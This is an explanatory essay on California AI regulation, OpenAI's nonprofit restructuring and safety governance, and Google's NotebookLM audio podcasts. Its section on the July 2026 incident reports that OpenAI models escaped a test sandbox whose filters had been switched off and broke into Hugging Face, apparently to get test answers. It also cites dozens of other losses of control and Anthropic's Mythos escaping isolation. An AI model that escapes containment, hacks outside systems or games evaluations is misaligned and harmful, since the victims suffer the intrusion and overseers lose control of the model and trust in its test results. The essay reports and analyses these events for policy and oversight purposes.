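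The federal government has meanwhile tried to limit what states can do. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. A comprehensive federal bill was still before Congress in November 2026, even though OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026).

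AB 2013, the law on training data, caused trouble that Mowshowitz had only partly foreseen. Since it took effect in January 2026, developers have had to disclose who owns their data, whether they bought or licensed it, whether it includes personal information, when they collected it and whether they used synthetic data. Mowshowitz considered most of this harmless and expected evasive answers, but he worried about copyright. He thought AI companies were using material they had no rights to, and that admitting they had, say, copied all of YouTube would invite lawsuits from the owners.

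Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law on different grounds. In the last days of 2025 it sued the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, and asked a federal court to block enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported that the company called AB 2013 an unconstitutional "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". In its complaint, quoted in PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, xAI argues that a trade secret is property whose value lies in its secrecy, and that courts in cases involving OpenAI and Perplexity AI had already treated training data as highly confidential. Both the risk to trade secrets and the benefit to the public depend largely on how general a "high-level summary" may be, since a developer that can comply in a few vague paragraphs would reveal little.

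The suit is evidence that a short, apparently modest law can impose a burden that a company considers worth fighting. It is weaker evidence for Mowshowitz's prediction that start-ups and academics would suffer most, because xAI is neither.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. To get an accurate result, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, apparently in search of the test answers. No one had told them to do this. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that Hugging Face discovered and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

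This case is awkward for people who want to regulate only the uses of AI, because it involved no malicious customer and no finished product. A rule about hiring software or medical advice would not have covered a model that the developer had not yet released. Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example doesn't help much either. It concerns a person who hides a bad purpose from a model, whereas in July the models chose the target themselves.

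They were still right that context matters. The same models would have been less dangerous with their filters on and in a better-built environment. But OpenAI controlled both, which supports Mowshowitz's narrower claim about the law that the developer is the one who can prevent this kind of harm.

Only part of SB 1047 would have applied to the incident, assuming the models met its thresholds, as OpenAI's most advanced ones very probably would. The bill exempted training and "reasonable evaluation" from its pre-release duties, so OpenAI would not have had to complete the risk assessment before the test, and the ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk would not have applied. But the state could have argued that an evaluation is not reasonable if the developer cannot contain it.

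The duties that began before training had no such exception. Under the text in AGORA, the required cybersecurity protections also had to prevent "unsafe post-training modifications", and the bill counted the removal of safeguards as a modification. A court might have had to decide whether switching off the filters was unsafe in this sense. But the provision fits this case imperfectly, because its drafters were mainly thinking of outsiders seeking access to a model, not of a model getting out.

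OpenAI would also have had to follow its own safety and security protocol during the test. California now alleges that the company broke its internal policies. If those policies had been part of that protocol, breaking them would have violated SB 1047.

The bill's reporting duty fits the incident most clearly. The models had acted on their own and the controls on them had failed, so the main question would have been whether this increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have argued that a break-in at one company fell far short of critical harm. The state could have answered that the test was increased risk, and that a model escaping and attacking a stranger's computers had shown such an increase. If the state was right, OpenAI would have had to report the incident within 72 hours.

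SB 53 did not require a report. It gives developers 15 days to notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services of a "critical safety incident", but KQED explained that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, so nobody in the state government knows how many similar failures other companies have kept to themselves. Even incidents that must be reported need not become public.

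Wiener told KQED shortly after the hack that he still considered SB 53 a strong but unfinished law. By September he was calling its failure to cover the hack a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 in 2025, but *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company now wanted a stronger version.

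California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two statutes, neither specific to AI. The first, the Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring that it did not provide. The second, the law of public nuisance, lets the state act against conduct that endangers the community at large.

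According to the complaint, hundreds of agents took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI had ignored or missed warning signs for weeks. It also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. The complaint rejects the idea of a "rogue" AI and calls the attack a foreseeable result of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. No court has ruled on these allegations. Barmann reported that an OpenAI spokesman told reporters the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He has a point, since Anthropic's Mythos model had also broken out of an isolated system, though a researcher had challenged it to try.

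The suit enforces existing law, as the Chamber of Commerce had asked in 2024. It also confirms Hendrycks's remark that developers could already be liable. But Bonta could not sue until four months after the attack, and he says he still lacks the full list of incidents. SB 1047's audits and 72-hour reports would have been most useful for getting him that information sooner, whether or not they would have prevented the break-in.

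### A ban in Congress

Some campaigners concluded from the incidents that better reporting would not be enough. In the same month as Bonta, the advocacy group Public Citizen and three other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the same Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and that the court must stop them. It relies heavily on the defendants' own statements, including a warning in Anthropic's stock-market filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

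*A Narrow Path* started from the same premise in 2024, and its central demand has now reached Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. According to Reason magazine's November 2026 article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

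The magazine's headline repeats the difficulty Mowshowitz had raised about *A Narrow Path*, of how to forbid dangerous systems without also forbidding the ones people already use. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. That ban would cover one of the four conditions *A Narrow Path* sets for its first phase, and legislators would still have to decide whether a coding assistant at an AI company violates the ban.

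## OpenAI's for-profit plan and Google's AI-made podcasts

SB 1047 would have put an outside check on AI companies. In the week of the veto, OpenAI was planning to end its own internal check, under which a nonprofit board controlled its for-profit subsidiary and a cap limited how much investors could earn. OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. It created the subsidiary in 2019 to raise money.

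### The plan and its critics

According to Mowshowitz's *AI #84*, OpenAI was raising $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. It planned to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. Many investors had encouraged the change, and the Wall Street Journal reported that investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert within two years. Mowshowitz therefore thought that the company might not survive a failed conversion.

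Senior staff were leaving at the same time. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, announced her departure on 25 September, and the researchers Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph left with her. John Schulman, a co-founder, had left for Anthropic, a rival, in August. The Journal reported that he was frustrated by internal conflicts and worried that the original mission was losing importance. It also reported that OpenAI had invited another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, to return and then withdrawn the offer.

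Vox journalist Sigal Samuel wrote that OpenAI as people knew it was dead. She argued that the for-profit plan concentrated power in Sam Altman, the chief executive, and took billions of dollars from a charity to give to investors, especially Microsoft. Mowshowitz called the plan "a clear theft of resources" and a breach of the board's duties, though he expected OpenAI to get away with it. Samuel concluded that special corporate structures and voluntary commitments were not enough and that the law had to provide independent oversight. Wiener's argument for SB 1047 was similar.

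Two former employees objected on more personal grounds. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, had joined OpenAI partly because of its nonprofit governance and profit cap, and she thought removing them now was at least as bad as never having had them. She objected to a broken promise, so paying the nonprofit would not resolve her complaint. Carroll Wainwright objected to Altman himself. The board had fired Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days and most of the directors left. Wainwright called the events of that year a successful coup by Altman and said people could trust neither him nor the company.

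OpenAI's most detailed replies date from 2025, after it had softened the plan. In a letter to California's attorney general that May, OpenAI (2025) said it was complying fully with its legal obligations and that many of the arguments in a petition against it would "collapse under a fair account of the facts". In a later statement, it argued that the change would let it raise the capital its mission required, and that the nonprofit's resources would grow with the business. On a page of its website, *Our structure*, OpenAI adds that it needs conventional shares to attract and keep talented staff.

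The argument about capital is plausible because frontier models are expensive to train. But it is partly circular, because some of the pressure to convert came from a refund right that OpenAI itself had granted. It also does not settle Samuel's question of who should control the company.

### What a charity must receive in return

The Journal explained that OpenAI's nonprofit, as a charity, was legally required to end up with assets at least as valuable as those it turned over to the business. Mowshowitz agreed, and thought the fair value of those assets was probably very large. At a valuation of $157 billion, each percentage point of OpenAI was worth almost $1.6 billion, so even a small error in the nonprofit's share would be expensive.

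The profit cap made that share hard to estimate. The nonprofit was entitled to the profits above the cap, which would be worth little if OpenAI became an ordinary successful company but an enormous amount if it built AGI and came to dominate the economy. A fair price therefore depended on how likely the second outcome was.

Control is even harder to price. A commercial buyer pays extra for control of a company because control can help it make more money. OpenAI's nonprofit held control partly so that it could give up money for the sake of safety, and if it sold that power, it could not regain it by making grants. The nonprofit therefore had to keep control to meet the safety objection, even if a generous price might have met the financial one.

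### The restructuring of October 2025

Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, began reviewing OpenAI's for-profit plan on 9 October 2024. The original proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under pressure from Jennings and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the revised deal on 28 October 2025, about a year before the investors' deadline.

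The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. The main terms appear in Delaware's announcement and in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

- The Foundation alone appoints the directors of the business and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
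- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, and at least one more director had to do the same within a year.
- The business must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of the mission.

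The Foundation received 26 percent of the business, worth about $130 billion at the time, and a warrant for more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft holds about 27 percent, and employees and other investors hold the remaining 47 percent. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft also keeps access to OpenAI's technology, including AGI models, until 2032.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The nonprofit does have far more money to spend soon, but it has lost its claim to everything above the profit cap, and the warrant restores only part of that claim.

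It is still hard for outsiders to judge whether 26 percent was a fair price. Delaware hired an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to analyse the deal. California agreed not to object on the understanding that the terms were "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Neither state's document shows the calculation.

Mowshowitz's prediction that OpenAI would get away with its for-profit plan was about half right. The company got rid of the profit cap and can now sell ordinary shares, but two state officials made it keep the nonprofit control it had planned to drop. They used existing charity law, without any statute on AI.

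### Nonprofit control in practice

Many critics doubted that the nonprofit's control over the business would mean much. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI did not respond to questions about how it would keep the Foundation independent. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control was "illusory", because no one had ever seen the nonprofit impose its values on the business.

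There is now some evidence against Weissman. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the safety committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that the company had not resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had campaigned against the original plan, quoted this testimony in a September review of OpenAI's compliance and called it encouraging. But the public does not know which models Kolter meant or what worried the committee.

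The coalition was less impressed by the committee's resources. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the business. Taylor testified in the same case that the business is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and he called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". His testimony is hard to reconcile with an agreement that lets the nonprofit's committee overrule the business on safety. OpenAI also hasn't said whether the committee knew of the escapes from test environments that preceded the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

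The boards also overlap heavily. In September 2026, OpenAI met the requirement for a second independent Foundation director by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. That leaves nine of the Foundation's 11 directors on both boards, according to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*. The site also cites a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares. The overlap means that most of the Foundation's directors would have to overrule a company they also help to run, though it does not prove that they put profit first.

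The Foundation's assets came to about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, though it had received the shares only in October. By December 2026 it had approved a further $1 billion in grants over eight months, the Chinese news site TMTPost reported. That is well under 1 percent of its assets. American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5 percent a year, but the Foundation is not legally a private foundation.

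OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive the sale.

### Hurried tests and iterative deployment

Mowshowitz also complained in *AI #84* that commercial pressure was already weakening OpenAI's safety work. His main evidence was the Journal's account of GPT-4o, released in May 2024. Executives wanted to announce the model before Google's annual developer conference. The safety staff worked 20-hour days and had no time to check their results, which were based on incomplete data and suggested the model was safe enough. According to people familiar with the project, a further analysis after the launch found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal limit for persuasion, meaning its ability to change people's beliefs and talk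 them into dangerous or illegal acts.

Mowshowitz did not think that GPT-4o was too dangerous to release, and he thought it reasonable to test it less thoroughly than a model that advanced the frontier. When someone asked mockingly where all the harm from GPT-4o was, he answered that managers had overridden a safety process to win a day's publicity, and that he saw no reason to expect them to follow it when the stakes were higher. The Journal's sources were anonymous, but it also reported that Murati had repeatedly delayed products she thought were not ready.

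Altman set out a different view of safety on 1 October at Dev Day, OpenAI's developer conference. He said the company's approach was to work out where a model's capabilities were going and then make that system safe. He described iterative deployment, the practice of releasing models in steps and learning from how people use them, as "our best safety system". He also said it was important to worry about the "sci-fi ways" that AI could go wrong, and that OpenAI had people thinking about them.

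Iterative deployment is useful because the public finds faults that no test team would think of, and finds them while models are still fairly weak. Mowshowitz objected that the approach works only if people can still correct what goes wrong. A company that builds the capabilities first will also be tempted to rush the safety work at the end. And a sufficiently capable model could be dangerous during training or internal tests, or be stolen before it was made safe.

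Later events support the last objection. The models that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test, so gradual release could not have revealed the danger. OpenAI's written safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, had also fallen behind its models' capabilities. Not For Private Gain found that in August 2026 the company classed its upcoming model Astra as having "critical" cyber capabilities before the framework set out any safeguards for models at that level. OpenAI did pause some of Astra's training and promised to update the framework.

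Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, responded to the departures of 2024 by saying that the company still put research first. Mowshowitz accepted that spending on research might well be rising even as the company turned towards products. But he distinguished capabilities research from safety research, and said that OpenAI had starved safety research of resources. OpenAI had once promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of superintelligence, but that team no longer existed by October 2024, and Brown's reply did not address this.

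### The Achiam correction

On the day Murati resigned, Altman named Joshua Achiam as head of a new "mission alignment" team. *AI #84* quoted a November 2022 post in which Achiam put the chance of "misaligned AGI doom" by 2032 at less than one in 100 million. He had put the chance of a smaller catastrophe, such as a major cyberattack, at about 3 percent. Mowshowitz took this to mean that Achiam did not believe in existential risk from misaligned AI, and called it "perhaps the worst possible sign" if he still held that view.

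Mowshowitz soon added a note to the newsletter saying that he no longer thought this an accurate description of Achiam's views. He had tried to reach Achiam for comment but had done it badly, and Achiam had missed the message. The following week he published a long correction, *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, after having Achiam check a draft for major errors. In it he apologised for confusing mission alignment with alignment, the technical work of making AI systems do what people intend, and for judging Achiam by one post without searching for others.

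In other posts, however, Achiam had written that existential risk "is real, even if unlikely" (2023) and that he considered himself one of the people worried about it (2021). His tiny estimate, which he elsewhere gave as one in a million, was of the chance that everyone would be dead within ten years. It did not include the chance that humanity would by then be on a course it could no longer change.

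Mowshowitz still thought nobody could justify so much confidence, even in the narrower claim. Achiam believed that the safety practices of other engineering fields would be enough for AI if companies adopted them, while Mowshowitz considered them necessary but far from sufficient. Achiam was arguably the more worried on one point. He had warned in 2023 that companies would willingly give AI power, so a safety plan that relied on keeping power from it would fail.

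OpenAI disbanded the team in early 2026, moving its seven members to other work and giving Achiam the title of chief futurist, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. By August, Achiam and the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, had both left the company. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists several such departures. Fortune (2026) reported that Zoph had meanwhile returned to OpenAI and left again after five months.

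### NotebookLM's podcasts

The subtitle of *AI #84*, "Better Than a Podcast", refers to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about documents the user uploads. In September 2024 Google added Audio Overviews, which turn those documents into a spoken conversation between two AI hosts. When the user presses a button, a language model writes a bantering dialogue that summarises the material and draws connections, and synthetic voices perform it. Google warned at launch that the hosts sometimes introduced inaccuracies.

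Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, was an enthusiastic user of NotebookLM. Carlos Perez, who writes about AI, thought Google might have stumbled on a new way of interacting with AI. He recommended giving NotebookLM one's own lectures or conversations and generating several podcasts from the same material, because each would interpret the material differently.

John Gruber, a technology blogger, listened to a 15-minute example and found it "surprisingly effective", but also "a bit vapid and phony". In the passage quoted by Willison (2024), he compared the conversation to a bowl of unseasoned white rice. Delip Rao, an AI researcher, uploaded a document of two words repeated over and over, and the AI hosts spent ten minutes discussing what it said about the meaning of art.

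Rao's joke shows a problem with Perez's advice. Several interpretations of a lecture may help its author see it in a new way, but a listener who has not read the source cannot tell an insight from something the hosts made up to fill time.

Mowshowitz tested the feature on *AI #84*. He first used a notebook that already held many of his older posts. Although he deselected them, the podcast still drew on them and became a general survey of several months of his newsletter. He admired the voices and noticed no factual errors, but he thought the podcast contained too little information to replace reading. He did learn from it which of his themes were coming across too strongly.

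He then put *AI #84* alone into a new notebook. The resulting podcast was more specific, and he advised other users to keep their sources short. But it took six minutes to cover what he could have read in a summary in about two. The podcast also said that OpenAI had become a public benefit corporation, when the company had only announced that it would try to.

Mowshowitz partly blamed his own wording and made the passage clearer. The mistake was still serious for a listener following the news, because the conversion was a year away and the most important part of the plan would change before then. His two trials show that an Audio Overview can sound as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. Two trials by one writer cannot establish how often Audio Overviews are wrong, and a dense newsletter full of quotations is a hard test.

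Since December 2024, listeners have been able to interrupt the hosts with questions. They can ask about a claim they doubt, though reading the source is still the surest check. In 2025 Google extended the feature from English to more than 50 languages and added other formats, including a critique of the user's material, a debate and a short briefing, which addresses Mowshowitz's complaint about length.
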